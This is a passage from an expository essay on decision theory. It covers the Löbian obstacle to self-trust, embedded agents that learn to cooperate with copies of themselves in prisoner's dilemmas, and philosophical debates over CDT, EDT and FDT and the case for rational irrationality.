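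So the agent can approve the successor only by checking every act itself. If its axioms proved the statement in step 3 for every b, they would also prove that every act, however disastrous, achieves G. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that an agent considering a rewrite can't affirm that its present reasoning is sound. Such an agent couldn't approve even an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle doesn't arise from the change of program.

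In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain of agents, in which each agent proves that creating the next one serves the goal. An agent can continue the chain by giving its successor weaker axioms that the agent can prove sound from its own. But that successor must give the next one even weaker axioms, so the agent can prove less after every rewrite.

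Trusting successors without proof causes its own problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Each day it trusts that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. Its later self reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button.

Löb's theorem helped FairBots to cooperate but prevents self-trust because the two tasks require different proofs. A FairBot needs a proof of one statement about one opponent, and its own program makes that statement true if it is provable. An agent that approves a successor has to prove that everything the successor might ever prove is true. Two proof-based twins can therefore prove that they will cooperate with each other, although neither can prove that the axioms they both use are sound.

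The problem extends beyond agents that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once they can express sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

Agents that reason with probabilities have an easier time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that some updateless agents would never strictly prefer to rewrite themselves. Their simplest result is for UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's expected payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces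 the same behaviour without one, perhaps by only pretending to rewrite. The two have the same expected payoff, so the agent has no reason to prefer the rewrite.

This strengthens the earlier argument for UDT's stability by stating exactly what makes a problem fair. It also shows that the argument fails for opponents such as CliqueBot. CliqueBot responds to a program's text, so two programs that behave alike can earn different payoffs against it.

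Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self to think. The calculation is also hard. An agent with two possible acts and ten possible observations has 1,024 policies, and its earlier, less capable self must compare them all. Demski and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for UDT1, which chooses one response at a time, but it requires much stronger assumptions. For example, each rewrite may change only one response. The agent must also value its future choice as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

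### Predicting one's own acts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies embedded agents that learn instead of rewriting themselves. AIXI's hypotheses describe only its environment. The paper replaces them with "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent starts with a prior over universes and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation.

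The agent learns from its own acts, so its choice can be evidence about what its twin will do. In one of their examples, adapted here to the standard payoffs, an agent considers two universes equally likely. Each twin cooperates with probability 90% in the first universe and defects with probability 90% in the second. Within each universe, the twins act independently. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, and the probability that its twin cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

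| | Chance that the twin cooperates | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates and learns from its act | 82% | 1.64 |
| Agent defects and learns from its act | 18% | 1.36 |
| Agent cooperates and ignores its act as evidence | 50% | 1 |
| Agent defects and ignores its act as evidence | 50% | 2 |

Neither twin affects the other in either universe. The link exists only in the agent's beliefs, because it doesn't know which universe it is in.

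Meulemans and colleagues call an agent's beliefs coupled if learning about its own policy can change what it believes about the rest of the world. They measure the coupling by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent thinks its own policy is equally likely to be "always cooperate" or "always defect". The mutual information is one bit if the agent is certain that its opponent has the same policy, and zero if it considers the two policies independent.

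An agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment behaves just like one that stands outside its world, even if it predicts its own actions. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, is such an agent. It learns nothing about a twin from its own choice, so predicting its own actions isn't enough to make it cooperate.

Coupled beliefs are often reasonable. Agents may resemble each other because they have a common origin, as relatives do, or because they found the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that accounts for such links predicts at least as well, averaged over its own prior, as one that has the same separate beliefs about itself and its environment but ignores the links.

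This supports the agents' beliefs more than their way of choosing. The agents compare acts using the probabilities of what they will observe given each act, which is EDT applied one step at a time. Meulemans and colleagues considered a causal version, in which the agent updates on its observations but not on its acts. They preferred the evidential version because it allows new forms of cooperation and is closer to how current AI models make predictions. They set FDT aside as hard to formalise in their setting.

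### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent can learn what its universe is like only if its prior gives that universe positive weight. A prior that does so is said to have a grain of truth. With such a prior, the agent's predictions eventually become as good as if it knew that universe's probabilities. This holds even if the other agents keep learning and changing, because a universe can include their learning.

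The condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies the other might follow, and works out its own best policy from that list. If player 1's best policy is missing from player 2's list, we can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may be missing from player 1's list. Adding that policy may in turn change player 1's best policy. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of problem to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build to prove it wrong.

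AIXI fails the condition when it meets another AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only environments that computer programs can generate, and no program can compute AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter examined a version that predicts its actions and observations together, but that version is still not among its own hypotheses.

One solution is a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer unaided. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and avoids contradictions by answering at random where any definite answer would refute itself. Meulemans and colleagues extend this method to embedded agents and prove that a second kind of oracle would also work if all the agents share one prior and plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With either oracle,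 the agents can consider every computable universe as well as universes that contain agents like themselves. But no computer can run such an agent, so these results show that the condition is consistent, not that a real agent would satisfy it.

The agents also need to give every possible act a positive probability, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Otherwise, they couldn't work out what would follow from an act they were certain not to take.

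A positive probability makes the question answerable but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose an agent considers only two universes, one in which both twins always cooperate and one in which both toss fair coins. If the agent defects, it must be in the coin-tossing universe, where defecting is worth 2 on average. If it cooperates, it could be in either universe, so it expects slightly less than 2. It therefore defects, however sure it was that both would cooperate. Demski and Garrabrant warn of a similar problem with an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent avoids turning right because it associates doing so with being damaged, regardless of what lies in that direction.

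### From Nash equilibrium to embedded equilibrium

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a convergence theorem for agents that stand outside their world. The agents play the same game repeatedly, see every move, know their own payoffs, and assume that the other players choose independently of them. If each agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

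The only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Agents that care only about the current round therefore end up defecting, even against exact copies. (If they also care about later rounds, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation, but that has nothing to do with being copies.)

Meulemans and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for embedded agents, which converge to a different kind of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold:

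- each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its acts are evidence for
- each agent's beliefs correctly predict what actually happens

The theorem covers the same repeated games as Kalai and Lehrer's. If every agent's prior has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for any margin of error there is a time after which, with high probability, the agents' policies and beliefs form such an equilibrium to within that margin. If the agents' beliefs aren't coupled, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

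The agents in this theorem plan over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues also study simpler agents that look a few steps ahead and then rely on predictions of their own later behaviour. Convergence for these agents requires a further condition. With priors of the kind AIXI uses, that condition fails unless the agents look further and further ahead as time passes.

Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be subjective embedded equilibria of the twin game. Suppose both players always cooperate, and each believes that if it defected, the other would defect with probability u. Each gets 2 from cooperating and expects 3 − 2u from defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium if u is at least a half. Suppose instead that both always defect, and each believes that if it cooperated, the other would cooperate with probability v. Each gets 1 from defecting and expects 2v from cooperating,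 so defection is an equilibrium if v is at most a half.

Experience never corrects u or v, because each describes what would follow an act that nobody performs. Even two dissimilar agents could keep cooperating because each wrongly believed that the other would match a defection. But in equilibrium, one player can't cooperate while the other defects, because the cooperator would get 0 and could be sure of at least 1 by defecting.

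Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which the players know one another's policies and share a single account of how those policies depend on each other. This account sets u and v, the probabilities for acts that nobody takes, so the players can't each choose their own values. If the account makes the twins match perfectly, u and v are both 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and mutual defection isn't. If it makes them independent, u and v are both 0, and the reverse is true. So embedded equilibrium doesn't resolve the dispute between the symmetry and dominance arguments, because specifying the account already means taking a side.

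Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium can produce. Meulemans and colleagues' guarantee that play approaches an embedded equilibrium requires all the agents to start with exactly the same prior over universes. Twins meet this condition automatically, but agents with different designs or histories generally don't.

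### Twins that have to discover they are twins

Meulemans and colleagues analyze two copies that play the dilemma repeatedly, with the standard payoffs, without knowing that they are copies. Each cares only about the current round, so neither can gain by building a reputation or threatening to punish. But each remembers the earlier rounds and can learn from them.

Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other player having the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the two policies being independent draws from the same prior. All the policies are deterministic. The agents are in fact identical and see matching histories, so they always make the same move.

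Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would have made the moves so far. If the players are copies, one draw explains both players' moves, which has probability m. If they are independent, it takes two draws, which has probability m². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now:

s = αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Cooperating then has an advantage of 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates if s is above one half. The advantage is the same for an FDT agent that assigns probability s to facing its own function.

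Suppose, for example, that α is 20%, that 10% of the prior over policies is on "always defect", and that each further round of defection eliminates half of the remaining weight.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability that the other player is a copy | Advantage of cooperating | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | −0.38 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | −0.13 | defect |
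| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | +0.08 | cooperate |

The agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. Each matching move makes coincidence less likely, so even mutual defection strengthens their belief that they are copies. Once they start cooperating, further matches can only strengthen it more.

If α is too small, the twins never reach that point. In this illustration, m can't fall below 0.1, because "always defect" is consistent with any number of defections. With α at 5%, the probability they assign to facing a copy never rises above about 34%, so they defect forever. Their predictions are accurate, and permanent defection is a subjective embedded equilibrium. The lowest α that leads to cooperation here is just above 9%.

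The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to an equilibrium, but the prior determines which one. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity. Describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones of similar complexity, so a prior that gives more weight to simple universes also gives more weight to copies. They prove that such a prior always couples an agent's beliefs about itself and the rest of the world to some degree, but the coupling may be too weak to produce cooperation, as the case with α at 5% shows.

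In a one-shot game, the agents have no earlier rounds to learn from, so they cooperate only if α is already above a half. Twins that know from the start that they are copies have an α of 1, so they cooperate immediately, as EDT agents do in the original problem. Learning matters for copies that have to find out that they are copies from behaviour, without reading any code.

### Games with unknown rewards

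The results become weaker when agents can't see everything and have to learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might keep cooperating with a defector because it believes any other action would bring a disastrous reward. It never tries another action, so it never finds out it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need to explore more actively, but leave open how agents with coupled beliefs should do so.

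In this setting, even agents that treat themselves as separate from their world can learn to cooperate with a copy. Such an agent might assign probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. Its calculations then match those of the embedded twins, and it starts cooperating under the same conditions. But it cooperates because it falsely believes that its action causes the other player's. The embedded agent gets the same payoffs without this false belief.

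### A fixed rule of choice

In these theorems, the agents' beliefs and behaviour converge, but the agents never choose a new decision procedure, and no experience could lead them to stop using EDT. The theorems therefore don't show that self-modifying agents would come to cooperate, or that an agent that began with another decision theory would adopt EDT.

Whether the twins cooperate depends on which decision rule they use. Suppose two copies hold the same coupled beliefs about universes but use the causal version, which doesn't treat their acts as evidence. After enough rounds, each may become nearly certain that it is playing against its copy, but it will still defect, by the dominance argument. It would also refuse an offer to make it choose by EDT, for the same reason that a CDT agent refuses to become a cooperator at t=3.

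## Does the argument show that cooperating is rational, or only that it pays to be a cooperator?

The argument from self-modification shows only that an agent can benefit from being a cooperator. A CDT agent at t=1 has good reason to install a program that will cooperate at t=4, and it can consistently believe that cooperating then will be irrational. Installing the program causes the copy to cooperate, but the later act of cooperating does not, and it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 unit. To conclude that the later act is also rational, one needs a principle that links its rationality to that of installing the program. Philosophers have argued about such principles since the 1980s.

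### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire the disposition that leads to it. In an example he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational. The robber can see that threats no longer work on him, and so has no reason to carry them out. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He called this "rational irrationality".

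Parfit considered the theory that each person should do whatever is best for themselves. Some people would be worse off if they were disposed never to act against their own interests, so the theory can require them to acquire a different disposition. Parfit denied that this refutes the theory, because the theory allows that people should sometimes become irrational. A causal decision theorist can say the same about the agent at t=1.

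The comparison with the drug is imperfect, though, because the rewritten agent, unlike the drugged man, can give a sensible reason for what it does. It is following the policy that had the best effects when judged from t=1. Nothing has gone wrong with its thinking, so its later act is irrational only if CDT is the right standard for judging that act.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the highest payoff one can realistically get from dealing with them. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh describes one reading of the standard behind the second step, on which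 a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt.

Gauthier contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act that is best for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. He assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

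To see when constraint pays, suppose that a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. With probability q, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. In all other cases both players defect. With the standard payoffs, the averages are:

- constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
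- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

Constrained agents do better than unconstrained ones if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other when they meet, q is the chance that an unconstrained agent fools a constrained one when they meet, and r is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth is, p must be more than eleven times q.

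Gauthier's principle makes cooperation rational for the agent that rewrote itself at t=1, since adopting the new program was rational by causal standards. It doesn't make cooperation rational for twins that already exist and can't see each other's code, because a causal reasoner at t=3 has no reason to adopt the disposition to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among the writers who explored similar ideas, but FDT goes further because it doesn't require an earlier time when adopting the disposition was rational.

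### Replies to Gauthier

Parfit's best-known reply, in *Reasons and Persons*, concerns two people on a desert island. One has a bomb, always carries out threats, and uses this to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming someone who reliably ignores threats, which is a rational change to make. But one day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave knows that refusing means death and refuses anyway. On Gauthier's principle the refusal is rational, because it expresses a disposition it was rational to adopt, but Parfit thought it plainly wasn't rational.

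Gauthier was not convinced, and Parfit argued the point again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He distinguishes reasons for wanting to believe a theory from reasons for thinking it true. If believing that it is rational to ignore threats protects people from threats, they have a reason to acquire the belief, but the protection is not evidence that the belief is true.

Gauthier had already narrowed his principle in a 1994 article, where he held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent still expects to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. The refusal over the coconut fails this test. Cooperation at t=4 passes, because the rewritten agent expects 2 and would have got 1 without the rewrite. So the coconut case doesn't show that Gauthier's idea fails for twins, although a defender of the narrower principle must still explain why the agent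 shouldn't now take the extra 1.

Parfit also questioned whether self-interest could support a rival theory at all. If the self-interest theory is true, any theory that conflicts with it is false, however useful, and if it is false, its support for a rival gives no reason to accept that rival. Gauthier's defenders answer that ordinary maximisation could be right when nobody else's choice depends on the agent's, and constrained maximisation when others respond to what they expect the agent to do. An agent could then use ordinary maximisation to select constrained maximisation without contradicting itself. This reply fits t=1, when only one agent exists, but it fits t=3 badly because the twin is making the same selection at the same moment.

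Another objection concerns what the disposition is. If it is a mechanism that forces the agent to cooperate, the agent has no choice at t=4, so the argument hasn't shown that cooperating is a rational choice. If the agent could still defect, it needs a reason not to. Its preferences may have changed, but then cooperating is simply what it now most wants to do.

Schwarz prefers to build cooperative agents by giving a CDT agent some concern for others instead of replacing CDT. With the standard payoffs, cooperating becomes the dominant act for an agent that cares about its twin's payoff more than half as much as its own. This may well be good engineering, but it changes the agents' preferences and so doesn't answer the original question. It is also risky unless the twin changes too, since an agent with unconditional concern for its opponent will cooperate with a defector and get 0.

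### Do twin dilemmas reward irrationality?

Critics of CDT often ask its followers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and Lewis in 1981, replied that some problems reward people for being irrational. In 1999 James Joyce illustrated the reply with a conversation between two people who have faced Newcomb's problem: Irene, who took one box and has a million dollars, and Rachel, who took both and has a thousand. Rachel says that the million was never there for her to take. She may wish she were the type of person who gets it, but she denies that this gave her any reason to leave the thousand behind. A twin who defects could likewise envy cooperators for having partners who cooperate.

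Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory, as when a predictor pays only those who follow the alphabetical rule. But that rule does badly almost everywhere else, so we already have grounds for calling it irrational. They argue that explaining FDT's success the same way begs the question, because the dispute is over whether FDT is rational. They add that Newcomb's problem is fair in their sense, since anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons.

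The twin dilemma passes this test in one respect. Nobody inspects how the players reason, and the payoffs depend only on their moves. Two copies that follow the alphabetical rule will choose "cooperate" over "defect" and earn 2 each, exactly as two FDT agents do. (This also means that earning 2 isn't proof of good reasoning.)

But an agent's payoff also depends on its twin's move, so the result of the comparison depends on which twin each agent faces.

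| Who the agents face | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Each faces its own copy | 2 | 1 |
| Both face a copy of the cooperator | 2 | 3 |
| Both face a copy of the defector | 0 | 1 |

Supporters of FDT use the top row. Causal theorists think a fair comparison puts both agents in the same circumstances, as in the other two rows. So the dilemma rewards the choice, rather than the way the agent reached it, only if the twin's move counts as part of what the agent chooses. Schwarz makes this objection to the idea of a fair problem. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He finds no neutral criterion by which FDT always does better.

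A theorem by Sjölander makes the causal theorist's side more precise. If agents have correct beliefs, and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their own acts, then CDT does at least as well on average as EDT. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because a person's theory may also affect the prediction. The twin dilemma violates it whenever someone installs a theory in both players, since the theory then affects each player's payoff through the other's move. In that sense the dilemma rewards having a certain theory, but only through the twin's ordinary behaviour, which is very different from rewarding people for the name of the theory they follow.

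Neal defends defection by asking whether cooperators do better. If we pair embezzlers at random, the cooperators are $1,000 worse off on average than the defectors. Cooperators can do better on average only if embezzlers belong to groups with different rates of cooperation and each is paired with someone from their own group.

Suppose two groups are the same size, with 90% cooperators in one and 10% in the other. With the standard payoffs, the averages are as follows:

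| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Mostly uncooperative group | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Both groups together | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Defectors do better by 1 in each group, yet cooperators do better overall because most of them belong to the cooperative group. Neal thinks people should defect because they can't choose their group. That seems right for embezzlers who only resemble each other. But each pair of exact twins is its own group, and it never contains both a cooperator and a defector. No actual cases then support the comparison within groups, which favours defecting. A causal theorist must defend it only as a claim about what would have happened if one twin had chosen differently.

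Yudkowsky and Soares also try to show that CDT goes wrong where nobody rewards irrationality. In their version of an old story, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or another city tomorrow, and will be waiting in the predicted city. A CDT agent treats the probability that Death is in Damascus as unaffected by its own choice, so whatever that probability is, at least one city seems to offer a 50% chance of survival or better. Someone then offers the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and using the coin would give it a real 50% chance of surviving. It turns the coin down because the coin seems to offer no improvement, even though the agent knows it will certainly die without it.

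In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) offer further counterexamples to CDT, including one where they think the best act is causally dominated. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't accept that CDT gets such cases wrong. Still, the coin case makes it harder to dismiss every complaint against CDT as envy of people who happened to benefit from a strange problem.

### The fallacy of the twins

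The game theorist Ken Binmore has a more basic objection, that the symmetry argument commits what he calls the fallacy of the twins. Two rational players in the same position will choose alike, but this follows from each choosing rationally. The symmetry argument treats it as a limit on what each player can choose. It rules out the two outcomes where the players choose differently, which leaves mutual cooperation as the better of the remaining two. But if defecting is the rational choice, the players will still choose alike, because both will defect.

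This objection is very strong against Hofstadter's argument about superrational strangers. He relied on the players making the same choice because they are both rational. But that is as consistent with mutual defection as with mutual cooperation, so we can't use it to work out which act is rational.

The argument is not circular for exact twins, because two copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs make the same move whether or not that move is rational. An agent can therefore know that their moves will match before it has any view about what it should do.

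A follower of Binmore can answer that such twins aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma. If only two outcomes are possible, a single chooser is picking between payoffs of 2 and 1, and nobody disputes that 2 is better. That may be a reasonable way to define the game, but Neal says of a similar point by Bermúdez that it is merely a dispute about terms and doesn't tell the players what to do. Whatever we call their situation, the twins are still in separate rooms, and each still has to choose between two buttons.

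The symmetry argument can also be made without any claim about what the twins are able to do. An EDT agent can accept that it is free to defect and that all four outcomes are possible, and still cooperate because it expects a lower payoff if it defects. If the twins' choices match 90% of the time, for instance, all four outcomes sometimes occur, yet cooperating has the higher conditional expected value. Binmore's charge therefore doesn't apply to the evidential version of the argument. But that leaves open whether an agent should act on conditional expected value or on what its act would cause.

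### The best procedure and the right act

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that FDT's supporters confuse two things that moral philosophers distinguish: a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. A chess player wins by checkmate, but one who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and needs rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises than by calculating the effects of every act.

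MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts, whereas most claims that FDT agents get more utility are about which decision procedure is best to have. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world and would look like none of these theories, since nobody has time to do the calculations they require.

MacAskill proposes to keep CDT and apply it to everything, including acts, rules and characters. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though being a cooperator is the right way to be, for instance because other people can tell what someone is like and treat them accordingly. This matches what a CDT agent concludes at t=1. At t=3, with the code hidden, none of his reasons for being a cooperator applies, so his theory favours both defecting and being a defector.

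Schwarz similarly distinguishes the rule an engineer should build into an agent from the choice the agent should make. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT in a world like ours. But he thinks the better test is which theory gives better results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. Someone facing blackmail can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, so FDT's advantage in avoiding blackmail seems irrelevant to him. In a comment on the post, he says that twins who stay silent do better but that the rational choice is still to confess.

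A LessWrong user called dxu replies to Schwarz that people can't assume they are in the real situation. To predict what someone would do if blackmailed, a predictor must consider a hypothetical version of that person, and the person deciding might be that version. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer seems right if the predictor only reasons about him, but less secure if it runs a detailed simulation. Neither twin is hypothetical, so dxu's reply has little bearing on the twin dilemma.

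In MacAskill's main counterexample, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one, and its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, an agent following FDT would take the left box. This violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one.

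Abram Demski, in his comments on the critique, defends the recommendation by considering the problem from before the prediction is made. An agent disposed to go left will almost never find a bomb there, and will nearly always save $100. By a rough calculation, that disposition is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to losing a very favourable bet and then calling it unwise. The comparison is not quite exact, since a gambler bets before seeing the result, whereas this agent can see the bomb and still avoid it.

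Another commenter points out that following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave an agent worse off. In a case of Parfit's, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will rescue them only if he predicts that they will pay him later. Once in town, the passenger is certain to be better off not paying, so the driver will probably leave behind anyone who follows the principle.

Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to the ordinary twin dilemma, because neither twin knows what the other will do. It does apply to the version with a coin, in which one twin sees the other's move before choosing. If the other has cooperated, the principle requires the twin who sees this to defect and get 3 instead of 2. Someone can therefore reject FDT because of Bomb and still think that ordinary twins should cooperate, as EDT agents do.

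Demski also questions whether separating acts from procedures helps CDT. If we may evaluate anything, we may evaluate "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". Changing that output would change what every machine running the algorithm does. So for twins, CDT recommends cooperating when it evaluates the shared output, but defecting when it evaluates the act in one room. A twin can't follow both recommendations, because it can't make its act differ from the output. MacAskill can reply that the agent controls only its own machine. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, though this worry is weaker for exact copies than for a predictor that works differently.

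### Must a theory of rational choice recommend itself?

An agent that can modify itself may want, by CDT's own standard, to stop using CDT. Demski thinks this decides an otherwise even dispute in FDT's favor. He notes in his comments on MacAskill's critique that CDT and EDT agents would both choose FDT over their own theories for many later problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. For CDT, this holds only where the relevant predictions or copies are made after the change. Still, a person who uses CDT to choose how to make decisions may conclude that they should decide in some other way, which seems a poor result for a theory meant to guide choice.

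Lewis made a similar demand of methods for learning from evidence. In a 1971 paper he argued that nobody can fully trust a method if, by its own estimates, some rival is more accurate. Causal theorists can accept this about beliefs and deny that it carries over to choices. Someone who uses such a method has reason to doubt the beliefs it produces, but CDT gives an agent no similar reason to doubt that it should defect at t=4. A CDT agent judges both the rewrite and the later move by their effects, and gets different answers because those effects differ.

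The demand is also too strong unless it is restricted to problems that are fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and where he would therefore want his daughter to adopt any other theory.

CDT still fails this narrower test at t=1, because the person who copies the agent doesn't care which theory it uses. The CDT agent wants to change because of how it would later act, which makes CDT's failure more telling than FDT's failure in the world with the stake. CDT's failure gives designers a good reason not to leave an agent running CDT if someone may copy it later. Whether it also shows that CDT is the wrong standard for single acts depends on whether such a standard must benefit the agents who live by it, which Parfit denied.

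When the twins already exist and can't read each other's code, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend themselves, so the self-recommendation test can't show which of them is right about the original dilemma.
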